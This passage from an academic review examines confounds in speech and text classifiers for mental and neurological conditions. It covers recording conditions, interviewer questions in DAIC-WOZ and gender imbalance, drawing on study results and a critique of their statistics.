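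The classifier reached an AUC of 0.873. Jelić and colleagues then adjusted its features for the recording's average level, its low-frequency energy and any constant electrical offset in the waveform. The AUC fell to 0.806. The adjustment misses any effect of the room that these three measures do not capture, and it removes real information if patients actually speak more quietly.

Testing the classifier on the original, unprocessed recordings without retraining brought a larger drop, to an AUC of 0.639 (95% CI 0.514 to 0.763). These recordings were also longer than half a second, so the lack of processing may not be the only cause. There is a more specific concern about the classifier's most important feature, the asymmetry of the waveform. In the unprocessed recordings, its correlation with diagnosis was −0.345, but accounting for level and low-frequency energy reduced this to −0.042.

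Jelić and colleagues also checked whether the controls' recordings grouped by site, and found no clear grouping. This is only mildly reassuring, because the controls were recorded at seven other sites and none in the patients' room. Without recordings of healthy people in that room, no statistical adjustment can fully separate the effect of schizophrenia from the effect of the room. Recording even a few controls in the clinic would have helped.

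### Silence in five clinical datasets

In *All I Hear is Noise?*, Jouaiti and Ma (2026) looked for the Pitt problem in five other datasets. Four include speakers with and without a condition: depression (E-DAIC), Parkinson's disease (Neurovoz and MDVR-KCL) and dysarthria, a disorder of the muscles used for speech (TORGO). The fifth, UCLASS, includes only people who stutter, so the classifier had to tell whether a recording came from a clinic or from University College London.

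They trained the same type of classifier, built from a sequence of small decision trees, on the first second of each recording, the whole recording, or only the silence. About 80% of the speakers were for training and the rest for testing, with no overlap. The first second is interesting because it often contains no speech. In the depression interviews this was true of 84% of recordings, and in many of the others an experimenter was talking. Jouaiti and Ma repeated every test after denoising with the same software that Liu and colleagues had used, and tried three sets of features. The weighted F1 scores for wav2vec 2.0 features were:

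| Dataset | Speakers | Target | First second | Whole recording | Silence | Whole, denoised | Silence, denoised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TORGO | 15 | Dysarthria | 0.75 | 0.87 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.71 |
| E-DAIC | 275 | Depression | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| UCLASS | 128 | Recording place | 0.71 | 0.85 | 0.89 | 0.85 | 0.66 |
| MDVR-KCL | 37 | Parkinson's | 0.54 | 0.74 | 0.46 | 0.74 | 0.54 |
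| Neurovoz | 112 | Parkinson's | 0.72 | 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.74 | 0.62 |

UCLASS gives the most direct evidence that silence can reveal where a recording took place. Silence alone gave a score of 0.89, which fell to 0.66 after denoising, but the whole recording gave 0.85 both before and after. The recording place may still have affected the speech after the software removed the noise between words. Or the clinic and the university may have recorded different kinds of speakers, such as people of different ages. Either way, a lower silence score after denoising does not show that the speech is free of cues to the recording place.

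The TORGO results look equally striking but come from very few speakers. A fifth of 15 speakers is three, so one unusual voice or recording session could change the score considerably. Jouaiti and Ma found that loudness influenced the TORGO classifier most. After they equalised the loudness, the classifier still scored 0.92 on silence, so other cues must have been available. They also cite a 2023 study by Schu and colleagues, which found that dysarthria classifiers trained on TORGO often learned the recording environment.

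The two Parkinson's datasets gave different results. In MDVR-KCL, silence was useless with wav2vec features and the whole recording was much better, as one would hope. In Neurovoz, silence did better than guessing, even though everyone was reportedly recorded with the same equipment and in the same surroundings. The way Jouaiti and Ma identified silence may partly explain this. Their software initially counted a sound as speech only if it was at least 80% confident, so breaths and weak speech could have ended up in the "silence". In people with Parkinson's, those sounds may be real signs of the disease.

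### A recording shortcut or a weak depression classifier

For depression, Jouaiti and Ma report 18 scores across the different features and inputs, ranging from 0.60 to 0.75. Classifiers given silence often scored as well as those given the whole interview. They interpret such results as evidence that classifiers may be using something other than the speech they are meant to analyse. This conclusion holds only if the classifiers learned something.

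Jouaiti and Ma used the uncorrected E-DAIC labels, under which 66 of the 275 participants are depressed. A classifier that labelled everyone "not depressed" would have an F1 of 2 × 209 / (2 × 209 + 66) = 0.864 for the non-depressed class and zero for the depressed class. Its weighted F1 would be 0.864 × 209/275, or about 0.66. Labelling a random 24% of participants as depressed would give a weighted F1 of about 0.64. Eight of the 18 scores are no higher than 0.66.

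The best scores are not far from this level either. The test set, a fifth of the 275 speakers, would have only 55 people, so an accuracy of 75% has a margin of error of about 11 percentage points. The baseline also depends on how many of those 55 are depressed, which would be about 13 on average. If the number were 10, always answering "not depressed" would score 0.74, the same score the wav2vec classifier got on the first second, the whole recording and the silence. The match may be a coincidence, because Jouaiti and Ma do not report the class balance of their test set, and they weighted the classes equally in training to discourage one-sided answers. But three identical scores from such different inputs would make sense if the classifier had largely ignored its input.

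A weak classifier therefore explains the depression results at least as well as a recording shortcut does. In the Pitt corpus, classification from silence reached 98.9% accuracy against a baseline of 63%, so the silence was clearly informative. For E-DAIC, an AUC for silence alone, averaged over many random splits of the speakers, would be better evidence than a weighted F1 from one split. A shortcut like the one in Pitt is also less likely in E-DAIC, because its depression labels come from a questionnaire score rather than from recruitment as a patient.

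Jouaiti and Ma state that their experiments do not identify the source of the predictive cues or show that all of the performance comes from confounds. For depression, the experiments also do not establish that the classifiers performed well.

### Earlier work on depression and recording conditions

Depression researchers have treated recording conditions as a nuisance for at least fifteen years. *Automatic detection of depression in speech using Gaussian mixture modeling* (Sturim, Torres-Carrasquillo et al., 2011) applied factor analysis, a statistical method for separating sources of variation, to recordings of 35 people during six weeks of treatment for depression. Reducing the influence of the speaker and the recording channel in this way significantly improved the classification of depression severity. We would expect the correction to lower the baseline classifier's score if it had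 been using channel differences as a shortcut, so the channel seems to have acted mainly as interference here.

Mitra, Tsiartas and Shriberg (2016), in *Noise and reverberation effects on depression detection from speech*, added noise and echo to recordings from a 2014 depression competition. Standard MFCC features performed much worse when the training and test recordings had different conditions. Features designed to resist noise were much less affected, and spontaneous speech seemed more robust than reading aloud. These experiments show that recording conditions can disrupt a depression detector, but because the researchers added the noise themselves, the results don't show whether the original conditions were associated with depression.

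In smartphone recordings, almost every user has a different microphone and room. In *Depression Detection from Short Utterances via Diverse Smartphones in Natural Environmental Conditions*, Huang, Epps and colleagues (2018) studied 16 hours of speech from 887 speakers, or about 65 seconds each. They kept only the segments that were most clearly speech and normalised the features to reduce differences between phones. With these steps, their F1 scores were comparable to or better than those from longer, clean recordings made in one place. Normalising by phone manufacturer, gender or speaking task seemed to work better than training a separate model for each group. In research on bipolar disorder, Gideon and colleagues improved their mood predictions by processing the recordings to compensate for different phones, according to the systematic review *Smartphone-Based Monitoring of Objective and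 Subjective Data in Affective Disorders*.

Using many different devices can also keep a classifier from learning a shortcut. If depressed and non-depressed people use a similar mix of phones, the classifier cannot infer the diagnosis from the phone. *Robust Speech and Natural Language Processing Models for Depression Screening* (2024) offers some evidence that detectors can work across varied conditions. The AUC of its text and acoustic models was mostly stable across subsets defined by user or session information, with a few exceptions for the acoustic model. However, recording quality remained an important source of variation.

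No depression study described here has found anything like the Pitt result, where silence alone almost perfectly predicts the diagnosis. Researchers sometimes acknowledge the risk, as in the limitations section of *Acoustic-based machine learning approaches for depression detection in Chinese university students*, which mentions that the room may have left artefacts in the features. Such warnings don't measure the effect, and the most relevant measurements come from comparisons between recording sites.

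### Two clinics with opposite results

*Validating objective and scalable speech markers of depression* (Menne, Dörr and colleagues, 2026) compared patients and healthy controls at clinics in Aachen and Oldenburg, Germany. Each participant told one positive and one negative story from their own life, recorded by a tablet on a desk in a quiet room. The Aachen clinic used an Apple iPad Pro and the Oldenburg clinic a Samsung Galaxy Tab, and neither clinic fixed the exact distance between the tablet and the speaker's mouth.

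In Aachen, shimmer during the negative story averaged 14.7% for patients and 12.7% for controls. In Oldenburg, patients also averaged 14.7%, but controls averaged 16.9%, which reversed the difference between the groups. Shimmer in controls differed by 4.2 percentage points between the two clinics, about twice the difference between patients and controls in Aachen. Jitter showed a similar reversal. Measures of pauses and speaking time were generally more consistent between the clinics, although variation in utterance length rose with symptom severity in Aachen and fell with it in Oldenburg.

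An earlier classifier from the same research group had reached an AUC of 0.93 within the Aachen data. When Menne and colleagues trained new classifiers in Aachen and tested them in Oldenburg, the best speech-only classifier reached 0.63. It flagged 19 of the 20 patients but also 13 of the 19 controls. A classifier that had learned in Aachen to associate high shimmer with depression would wrongly flag Oldenburg controls, because they had more shimmer than the Aachen patients. Menne and colleagues confirm that their classifier used such voice-quality features.

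They attribute the reversal to differences in tablets, rooms and microphone distance. They reason that depression might weaken control of the vocal folds and so increase shimmer, but should not increase it in one city and decrease it in another. This explanation is incomplete, because each clinic used one type of tablet for both groups, so a change of tablet should have shifted patients and controls in the same direction. Instead, the patients' averages were the same at both clinics and only the controls' averages differed. Recording conditions could have reversed the effect only if they differed between patients and controls within a clinic, for example because one group sat further from the tablet.

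The participants in Oldenburg and Aachen also differed. The controls were 42 years old on average in Oldenburg and 26 in Aachen, and the Oldenburg patients had much milder symptoms. Menne and colleagues adjusted for age, education and sex, but a simple adjustment may not fully correct for such large differences. A model that used only those three variables had an AUC of 0.67 in Oldenburg, slightly above the speech model's. Both AUCs are imprecise because the test included only 39 people.

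The drop from 0.93 to 0.63 is good evidence that a depression detector can fail at a new site. It is weaker evidence that the original detector relied on cues from the recording conditions, since different patients, a different classifier and overfitting to a small sample could all have contributed.

### Pitch differences across many hospitals

The best evidence that some vocal signs of depression are more than recording artefacts comes from a much larger project. *Unraveling the associations between voice pitch and major depressive disorder* (Di, Rahmani and colleagues, 2024) compared interviews with Chinese women who had recurrent depression to interviews with Chinese women who had never been depressed. The interviewers recorded the patients in outpatient clinics but some of the controls in community health centres, which could have produced the same kind of confound as in the Pitt corpus.

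Di and colleagues adjusted for listeners' ratings of the background noise in each recording. They also compared patients with controls within each of 27 hospitals before combining the results, so differences between hospitals could not be mistaken for effects of depression. Among 5,681 women, 20 measures of pitch were associated with depression, and 16 of these associations replicated in a separate sample of 1,084. The depressed women tended to change pitch more slowly and spend less time in the upper part of their range. Microphones also affect measures of pitch less than they affect measures of loudness or shimmer.

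A classifier trained on the original sample reached an AUC of 0.90 on new participants, but not all of that performance came from the voice. A simpler model that used demographic details, accent and the noise rating, but no pitch measures, reached 0.70. Adding the pitch measures to the same type of model raised the AUC to 0.83, and switching to a more flexible model raised it to 0.90. The score of 0.70 does not show how much the noise rating contributed, because the model also used age, education and other variables.

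The successful replication does not rule out systematic bias in how the recordings were made, although Di and colleagues argue that it does. The second sample followed the same recruitment criteria and interview protocol, so if controls were again more likely to be recorded outside the clinic, the same bias would have appeared twice. Noise could affect even pitch measurements, because tracking errors can look like rapid changes in pitch, and a listener's rating on a short scale captures noise only roughly. Comparing only patients and controls recorded in the same clinics would address this possible bias more directly.

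## The interviewer's questions as a cue to the diagnosis

A transcript leaves out most effects of the microphone and the room, but it often includes what the interviewer said. Several research teams have given their classifiers both sides of the DAIC-WOZ conversations, arguing that Ellie's questions supply context for the answers. But her questions also depend on the answers. Ellie may ask many participants "have you been diagnosed with depression", but she is likely to follow with "how long ago were you diagnosed" only if they say yes. A classifier can therefore infer the answer from the follow-up question alone.

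Ellie's other lines are weaker clues. DeVault and colleagues found that the operators seemed to use a detailed sense of what an answer implied to decide when to ask for more. An "i'm sorry" or a "could you tell me more about that?" is therefore a clue to what the participant has just said, even though neither phrase mentions mental health.

### Classifying participants from Ellie's lines

In *DAIC-WOZ*, Burdisso, Reyes-Ramírez and colleagues (2024) measured how well a classifier could do with these clues alone. They trained two kinds of text classifier on either the participant's words or Ellie's from 107 interviews, and tested them on the 35 interviews in the validation set. One was a Longformer, a language model built for documents too long for standard models. The other was a graph network, which links words to the interviews they appear in and gives every word and every interview a probability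 of belonging to the depressed group.

| Classifier | Input | F1, depressed | F1, not depressed | Macro F1 | Depressed people found (of 12) | False alarms (of 23) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longformer | Participant | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.72 | 8 | 5 |
| Longformer | Ellie | 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 10 | 3 |
| Longformer | Both must agree | 0.70 | 0.88 | 0.79 | 7 | 1 |
| Graph network | Participant | 0.81 | 0.88 | 0.85 | 11 | 4 |
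| Graph network | Ellie | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.88 | 11 | 3 |
| Graph network | Both must agree | 0.87 | 0.94 | 0.90 | 10 | 1 |

The last two columns are derived from the paper's F1 scores and the class sizes, and do not appear in the paper itself. The graph network made four mistakes with Ellie's lines and five with the participants' words, so the 0.03 advantage for Ellie's lines reflects a difference of one person. The Longformer made five mistakes with Ellie's lines and nine with the participants' words. It is striking that Ellie's lines did as well as the participants' words, since her vocabulary in the training interviews was only 232 words, compared with 5,858 for the participants.

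To show how much the cue could raise a score, Burdisso and colleagues combined the two versions of each classifier, one trained on participants' words and one on Ellie's lines, and labelled a person depressed only if both versions did. The combined graph networks reached a macro F1 of 0.90, the highest score then reported on this dataset from text alone. The rule removed two of the three remaining false alarms but missed one more depressed person. The combined Longformer did worse than the version trained on Ellie's lines alone, because the version trained on participants' words missed a third of the depressed group.

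All of these scores are probably too high. Burdisso and colleagues tried 100 combinations of settings for each classifier and kept the one with the best macro F1, apparently on the same 35 interviews used for the reported scores, since the labels of the official test set were not public. The best scores are therefore partly due to luck. This raised the scores for both inputs, so it casts more doubt on how high the scores are than on the comparison between the inputs.

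### Locating the cue within the interview

If Ellie's follow-ups reveal the diagnosis, the cue should appear only once she starts asking about mental health. Burdisso and colleagues tested this by splitting each interview in half and retraining the Longformer on one half at a time. With Ellie's lines, the model reached a macro F1 of 0.60 on the first half and 0.84 on the second, the same as on her lines from the whole interview. The difference was smaller with the participants' words, which gave 0.67 for the first half and 0.73 for the second.

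The graph network scores individual words, so Burdisso and colleagues could map where the words it associated with depression occurred in each interview. These words were scattered through the conversation for the network trained on participants, but concentrated in a narrow band just after the midpoint for the one trained on Ellie. Almost every interview with a depressed participant had such a band, usually where Ellie asked about past mental health problems.

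In interview 381, the network relied on four of Ellie's questions, all from a passage about diagnosis and therapy. It did not use "have you been diagnosed with depression", presumably because people in both groups hear that question. The participant had been diagnosed at about the age of ten and had not gone to therapy since their teens. The PHQ-8 covers only the past two weeks. Ellie's follow-ups reflected the participant's history, which is related to their current state but can easily differ from it.

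### The same comparison in other interviews

Watawana and colleagues, a team that includes several of the same researchers, repeated the comparison in March 2026 on ANDROIDS and E-DAIC as well as DAIC-WOZ. They also reported results on the official test sets of the two American datasets. The macro F1 scores were:

| Interviews | Longformer, participant | Longformer, interviewer | Graph network, participant | Graph network, interviewer |
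|---|---|---|---|---|
| ANDROIDS, average of five folds | 0.79 | 0.98 | 0.93 | 0.97 |
| DAIC-WOZ, validation | 0.71 | 0.73 | 0.85 | 0.88 |
| DAIC-WOZ, test | 0.68 | 0.53 | 0.59 | 0.62 |
| E-DAIC, validation | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.74 |

The interviewer's lines gave clearly better results only in ANDROIDS. On the DAIC-WOZ validation set, the Longformer trained on Ellie's lines scored 0.73, although the same kind of model had scored 0.84 on the same 35 interviews two years earlier. The difference amounts to three people and suggests that these scores depend heavily on the settings.

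The DAIC-WOZ test set gives a fairer comparison than the validation set because Watawana and colleagues had already chosen the settings using the validation set. The graph network's scores were 0.26 lower on the test set with either input, as expected if the validation scores were partly luck. The Longformer did worse with Ellie's lines than with the participants' words. Its F1 scores imply that both versions wrongly flagged five of the 33 people who were not depressed, but that the version trained on Ellie's lines found three of the 14 depressed people, compared with seven for the version trained on participants' words.

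Watawana and colleagues suggest that a model that takes account of meaning, like the Longformer, may be partly protected from such shortcuts. This explanation is odd because the model was trained only on Ellie's lines. If her follow-ups reliably indicated depression in new interviews, the model should have scored well whether or not it used their meaning. A simpler explanation is that the cue is less reliable than the validation results suggested, or that 107 training interviews were too few for the Longformer to learn it properly.

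On the E-DAIC test set, the Longformer scored 0.56 with the interviewer's lines and 0.40 with the participants' words. Always answering "not depressed" would also score about 0.4, so the participant version had learned nothing useful for these interviews. The gap between the two scores is therefore weak evidence of how informative the interviewer's questions are.

The question pattern persists in the E-DAIC test set, where Ellie runs without a human operator. She distinguishes yes from no and sorts answers into positive, negative and neutral, so her next line can still depend on the reply. The graph network again relied on a few questions, mainly "How do you cope with that?", "Do you still go to therapy?" and "Do you feel therapy is useful?" In one published excerpt, the therapy questions follow a diagnosis of PTSD, so the cue may reflect treatment for any psychological problem rather than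 depression.

Language models that have not been trained on these interviews are much worse at detecting depression from Ellie's lines than classifiers that have. Lin gave the eleven open models only Ellie's side of the DAIC-WOZ conversations and asked them to rate the participant's symptoms. The median AUC was 0.59, just short of the 0.60 that Lin had predicted in advance. An earlier run had met the prediction, but only because two faulty outputs caused the analysis to omit one model. Burdisso and colleagues' graph network, also using Ellie's lines, gave yes-or-no answers that correspond to an AUC of about 0.89 on the validation set. Part of that gap reflects luck in choosing settings. The rest probably comes from training, which can teach a classifier what a particular follow-up tends to mean under Ellie's protocol, whereas an untrained model has only the wording to go on.

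### Near-perfect scores from minimal prompts

The ANDROIDS result is the strongest and the hardest to explain. A macro F1 of 0.98 corresponds to about two mistakes among 116 people, yet the interviewers had instructions to say as little as possible. The graph network concentrated on questions about the participant's family, work and past week, which seem suitable for anyone, rather than on questions about diagnosis or therapy. The mechanism that fits Ellie's interviews therefore does not obviously apply.

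One possible explanation is that the interviewers knew who was a patient and who had come through word of mouth, which could have affected what they asked and how they phrased it. Italian has formal and informal words for "you", and an interviewer who addressed patients formally and acquaintances informally would reveal the group in almost every question. Watawana and colleagues did not test for this, and the short excerpt they print contains both forms.

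Another possible explanation is how the researchers obtained the interviewers' words, though this is an inference from their method and examples, not something they measured. ANDROIDS has no transcripts, and E-DAIC provides only the participants' side. Watawana and colleagues therefore took the start and end times of the participants' turns, treated the gaps between them as the interviewer's turns, and ran both through Whisper, a speech recognition model. A gap contains the interviewer's question, but also the silence before the participant replies and any background noise.

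The published E-DAIC excerpts contain transcription errors. In one, the interviewer, Ellie, appears to interrupt a depressed participant's answer about coping by saying "Thanks for watching!" This is a common sign-off in online videos, and speech recognition software trained on web audio can produce such phrases from silence or noise. In another, Ellie appears to ask "Do you feel like they're possessive?" and the participant replies that it is very useful, so the actual question was almost certainly whether therapy was useful. In a third, Ellie's "why did you stop" appears as the participant's line, so the participant-only classifiers also received some of her questions.

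Like differences in recording conditions, these errors could raise the scores only if they were more common in one group. Depressed people tend to pause for longer, so their interviews may contain more silence and produce more invented phrases. Differences in background noise between rooms could have a similar effect, which would carry the recording shortcuts of the previous section into the text. In either case, a classifier trained on text attributed to the interviewer would partly be detecting pauses or rooms.

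Transcription errors cannot explain the DAIC-WOZ results, because those interviews were transcribed by hand. The effect of such errors on the ANDROIDS and E-DAIC results is unknown. Watawana and colleagues acknowledge that recognition and segmentation errors may have influenced their comparison, and report a word error rate of 15.3% for the E-DAIC participants. But that rate measures the disagreement between two programs, because the reference transcripts, as Ringeval and colleagues describe, came from Google's speech recognition service. It also doesn't cover the interviewer's speech. Since E-DAIC includes the DAIC-WOZ participants, researchers could compare the manual and automatic transcripts of Ellie's lines for the same people. For ANDROIDS, they could discard every gap in which a human listener hears no speech and retrain the classifier.

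### When the questions are legitimate evidence

A psychiatrist reading a colleague's interview would consider the questions as well as the answers. When an attentive interviewer asks more about therapy or offers sympathy, they are responding to something they noticed, and a history of depression makes a current episode more likely. Burdisso and colleagues treat Ellie's prompts as a source of bias, but they also observe that therapists adapt their questions when they suspect depression. The prompts can be a shortcut or fair evidence, depending on what the classifier is for.

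Suppose a clinic wants to search its archive for past interviews that deserve a second look, and all of them followed one protocol. The interviewer's questions are legitimate evidence here, because the clinic can use information from either speaker. The classifier should still have to outperform a simple alternative, such as looking up whether the patient answered yes to a question about past diagnosis, since the clinic wouldn't need a classifier whose success depends on detecting that answer.

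Screening is most useful for finding people whose depression nobody has noticed. They have no diagnosis or therapist to talk about, so Ellie would not ask them her most revealing follow-up questions. A classifier that relied on those questions could have a high overall score and still miss these people. Researchers could measure this by reporting how many depressed people it finds, separately for those with and without a previous diagnosis. The classifier would be of little use in an app that asks everyone the same questions, as in the EATD recordings. It would also help little in tracking recovery, since a past diagnosis doesn't change when the symptoms go away.

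The questions are also a shortcut if the classifier is supposed to give a clinician an independent second opinion. A doctor who suspects depression asks more about it, so the output of a classifier that picks up on those questions reflects the doctor's own suspicion. Agreement between the two would then look like confirmation, even though the classifier added no independent evidence.

A related problem arises when the label comes from the interview. In *"Mirror" Large Language Model Evaluations of Depression are Criterion Contaminated*, Li, Hussain and colleagues (2025) gave 110 people recruited at a university two interviews, one about their life history and one about the diagnostic criteria for depression. Language models predicted the diagnostic interview's score almost perfectly from that interview's transcript, and less well from the life history transcript. But predictions from both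 transcripts correlated about equally, at roughly 0.54, with a separate questionnaire, the PHQ-9. Much of the diagnostic transcript's advantage had come from matching the procedure that produced the score. Li and colleagues conclude that such tests measure whether a model agrees with a rater, not whether it can detect depression.

DAIC-WOZ largely avoids this circularity, because participants filled in the PHQ-8 before they met Ellie. As long as the operators did not know the scores, their follow-up questions were independent evidence about the participants, which is a reason to treat them as legitimate. ANDROIDS is more doubtful, because its interviewers may have known who was a patient. If they did, the diagnosis could have influenced their questions directly, and a classifier would only be recovering what they already knew. A classifier trained on a language-model dataset could do the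 same if the prompts gave away the label.

For some prediction targets, the interviewer's words are an obvious source of information. In *Augmenting Interviewer Judgments of Patient Experience with Automatic Language Analysis*, Shi, Balazia and colleagues (2026) tried to predict how 38 patients with depression rated their conversations with an interviewer. The ratings covered whether the patient felt better afterwards, found the conversation helpful and could easily share personal information. All the patients were depressed, so the interviewer's questions could not reveal who had depression. No patient appeared in both the training and test data.

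Across 106 sessions, a simple linear model predicted the ratings better from the interviewers' words (correlation 0.298) than from the patients' words (0.192). Using both gave 0.286. The patients were partly rating the interviewer's behaviour, so excluding the interviewer would discard relevant evidence. However, the predictions were weak, and the model's average error was slightly larger than if it had always guessed the mean rating. The comparison also does not rule out a confound. If some interviewers consistently received higher ratings, a model could learn to recognise their phrasing.

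The distinction is becoming relevant to ordinary medical care. Lin points out that automatic note-taking systems now record whole visits, so a language model asked to rate a patient may also receive the doctor's words. In the DAIC-WOZ interviews, switching from the participant's words to the full conversation typically changed 11% of a model's screening decisions. When every version had to select the same number of people, the switch changed the decision for 17% of participants. These figures do not show whether including Ellie's words made the decisions better or worse. Lin recommends testing whether the clinician's words drive a rating before using it in care. Removing the clinician's words as a precaution would still leave the patient's history in the transcript, because someone who is asked about therapy will usually talk about it.

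## Gender and other demographic differences

A participant's voice usually reveals whether the speaker is a woman or a man, even if the recording leaves out the interviewer. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Gender Bias in Depression Detection via Counterfactual Inference*, cite research showing that depression is about twice as common among women as among men. If the training data have a similar pattern, a detector can reduce its errors by giving women's voices higher scores, whether or not it has learned any sign of depression.

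Gender is also much easier to hear than depression. Yang, El-Attar and Chaspari (2024), in *Deconstructing demographic bias in speech-based machine learning models for digital health*, measured pitch in recordings of public speaking. Converted from their semitone scale, the averages are about 228 Hz for White women and 125 Hz for White men. Cantor-Cutiva, Carrillo-González and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Voice Acoustics in Depression Assessment*, combined six studies and found that depressed speakers' pitch was only 1.82 Hz lower on average, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A depression detector will pick up gender first, although depression may affect other features more strongly, such as how quickly pitch changes.

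Yang and colleagues also ranked the 88 eGeMAPS features by how well each separated depressed from non-depressed people in the DAIC-WOZ training set. The top five were four measures of pitch and one of vocal resonance, and all five were among the 20 features that best separated women from men. Depression is more common among the women in this training set, so pitch would be associated with depression even if depression did not affect it. Ranking the features separately for women and men would remove this problem.

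### Real differences and accidents of sampling

A baseline predictor that gives every woman a score of 1 and every man a score of 0 shows how useful gender is as a cue. Its AUC is the average of the share of depressed people who are women and the share of non-depressed people who are men. For the DAIC-WOZ training set, this is (17/31 + 49/76)/2, or about 0.60. The table uses counts from Bailey and Plumbley for the training and validation sets and from Hu and colleagues for the test set.

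| Portion of DAIC-WOZ | Depressed women | Depressed men | Gender-only AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 17 of 44 (39%) | 14 of 63 (22%) | 0.60 |
| Validation | 7 of 19 (37%) | 5 of 16 (31%) | 0.53 |
| Test | 7 of 24 (29%) | 7 of 23 (30%) | 0.49 |
| All | 31 of 87 (36%) | 26 of 102 (25%) | 0.56 |

Gender predicts the label modestly in the training set, barely in the validation set and not at all in the test set. Yang and colleagues calculated a *p*-value of 0.066 for the gender difference in the training set, which is consistent with the earlier suggestion that chance produced much of it.

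If a detector relies on a demographic difference that arose by accident of sampling, its score falls in the next sample, where the difference disappears. A real difference persists, so a detector that relies on it can keep its advantage in new data from the same population. But that detector is only reproducing the difference in depression rates between women and men, not detecting depression in individuals, so it flags more healthy women and misses more depressed men.

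A real gender difference in depression rates, of the size found in surveys, would not raise scores much. In a population with equal numbers of women and men, if 10% of women and 5% of men were depressed, a classifier using only gender would have an AUC of 0.59. Gender alone therefore cannot explain a score of 0.8 or 0.9.

### Balancing the training data

Bailey and Plumbley tested whether a depression detector relied on gender by removing the association between gender and depression from its training data. They rebuilt DepAudioNet, a neural network from the 2016 competition that takes a mel-spectrogram (the energy in 40 frequency bands over time) as input. They suspected that mel-spectrograms emphasise pitch and other features that reveal gender, so they also built versions that take the raw audio waveform.

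To balance the training data, they randomly selected 14 recordings from each of four groups: depressed women, non-depressed women, depressed men and non-depressed men. They chose 14 because the training set has only 14 depressed men. They tested every model on the original validation set. The arrows in the table show the change in F1 from unbalanced to balanced training. The second column gives the number of passes through the data between reductions in the learning rate.

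| Input | Passes | Average F1 | F1, depressed women | F1, depressed men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mel-spectrogram | 2 | 0.627 → 0.539 | 0.619 → 0.397 | 0.279 → 0.264 |
| Mel-spectrogram | 3 | 0.634 → 0.549 | 0.641 → 0.449 | 0.277 → 0.324 |
| Raw audio, one filter layer | 2 | 0.604 → 0.609 | 0.537 → 0.470 | 0.417 → 0.502 |
| Raw audio, one filter layer | 3 | 0.619 → 0.641 | 0.547 → 0.418 | 0.471 → 0.555 |
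| Raw audio, two filter layers | 2 | 0.648 → 0.617 | 0.582 → 0.419 | 0.387 → 0.507 |
| Raw audio, two filter layers | 3 | 0.658 → 0.630 | 0.615 → 0.462 | 0.267 → 0.598 |

Bailey and Plumbley describe the first result as a 14.0% drop, which is a relative change. F1 fell by 0.088, which is 14% of 0.627. For raw audio, the relative changes ranged from a 4.8% fall to a 3.4% rise, and Bailey and Plumbley conclude that raw audio may be more robust to gender bias.

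The separate F1 scores for women and men allow an estimate of how many people each model flagged as depressed. Before balancing, the first mel-spectrogram model flagged about 61% of the women in the validation set and 12% of the men, although the depression rates were 37% and 31%. After balancing, it flagged about 30% of the women and 22% of the men. These estimates are rough, but a change this large is good evidence that the model had been using gender.

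The raw-audio models seem to have used gender too. The one with the highest F1, 0.658, flagged about 43% of women and 5% of men as depressed before balancing, and 33% of women and 48% of men afterwards. Its overall F1 changed little because it did worse on depressed women but much better on depressed men. A stable overall score is therefore weak evidence that a model ignores gender.

### How much gender raised the score

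Gender predicts depression so weakly in the validation set that using it could hardly have helped any of these models. If the first mel-spectrogram model had flagged 61% of women and 12% of men at random, it would have found 4.9 of the 12 depressed people on average. If it had flagged the same number of people at random regardless of gender, it would have found 4.6. The drop in F1 from 0.627 to 0.539 corresponds to about two extra errors among 35 people, so losing the gender cue probably explains only a small part of the drop.

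A smaller training set is another possible explanation, but balancing only reduced it from 62 recordings to 56, because the unbalanced models already used just 31 non-depressed recordings to match the 31 depressed ones. The six removed included three of the 17 depressed women, which may have made depression in women harder to learn. With so few recordings, the results could also depend on which ones were selected, and repeating the selection many times would show how much.

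Hu and colleagues provide a useful comparison because they used the official test set, where gender has no predictive value. They combined the original training and validation sets and balanced them by keeping 19 people from each of the four groups, or 76 of the 142. They tried two neural networks that took the participant's gender as an extra input. Before balancing, the networks flagged women 2.6 and 1.9 times as often as men. Afterwards, the ratios were 0.96 and 0.84.

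After the training data were balanced by gender, F1 fell from 0.626 to 0.593 for one network and from 0.776 to 0.726 for the other. Losing a gender advantage cannot explain these falls, because using gender did not help on this test set. Losing almost half the training data might explain them, but the falls amount to only one extra error for the first network and two for the second, among 47 people. A score can therefore fall after balancing even if the original score was not inflated. Hu and colleagues also tested a way to subtract gender's effect from the prediction without discarding data, an approach that fits with the removal methods discussed later.

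### Equal error rates and gender shortcuts

Fairness researchers often test whether a detector makes the same kinds of mistakes equally often for women and men, which is different from testing whether it uses gender as a shortcut. Suppose 40 of 100 women and 20 of 100 men are depressed, and a detector finds 70% of the depressed people and wrongly flags 20% of the others in each group. Its error rates are equal, but it flags 40 women and 30 men because more of the women are depressed. Flagging one group more often therefore does not by itself show that a detector uses gender as a shortcut.

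A detector can have equal error rates for women and men and still use gender as a shortcut. If depression were harder to hear in women's voices, for example, adding a fixed amount to every woman's score might let the detector find the same share of depressed women as of depressed men.

Error rates can also differ between men and women when gender does not predict the label. In *Bias and Fairness in Self-Supervised Acoustic Representations for Cognitive Impairment Detection*, Gulzar, Riedhammer and colleagues (2026) used the Pitt recordings to detect cognitive impairment. They balanced the data to 39 people in each combination of gender and diagnosis. Their classifier detected 74% of impaired people of either gender, but correctly identified 86% of healthy men and only 73% of healthy women as healthy. Its AUC was also lower for women (0.769) than for men (0.824).

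Gulzar and colleagues suggest that the pretrained wav2vec network represents women's speech less well than men's. This is plausible, but each test set contained only about 12 healthy women, so the 13-point gap amounts to one or two people per test. The balanced groups also still differed in age, with 46 of the 78 healthy participants aged 65 or younger, compared with 26 of the 78 impaired participants.

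Cheong, Kuzucu and colleagues, in *Towards Gender Fairness for Mental Health Prediction* (2023), found another possible source of unequal errors in D-Vlog, a collection of 961 YouTube video diaries. About 58% of the women's videos and 57% of the men's are labelled depressed, so gender alone predicts the label barely better than chance (AUC 0.51). The detector's error rates were still very unequal, in favour of men, by one of four fairness measures. Cheong and colleagues point out that the standard preparation cuts every video at 596 seconds. This shortened 41% of the women's videos but only 30% of the men's, so the detector lost more information about women.

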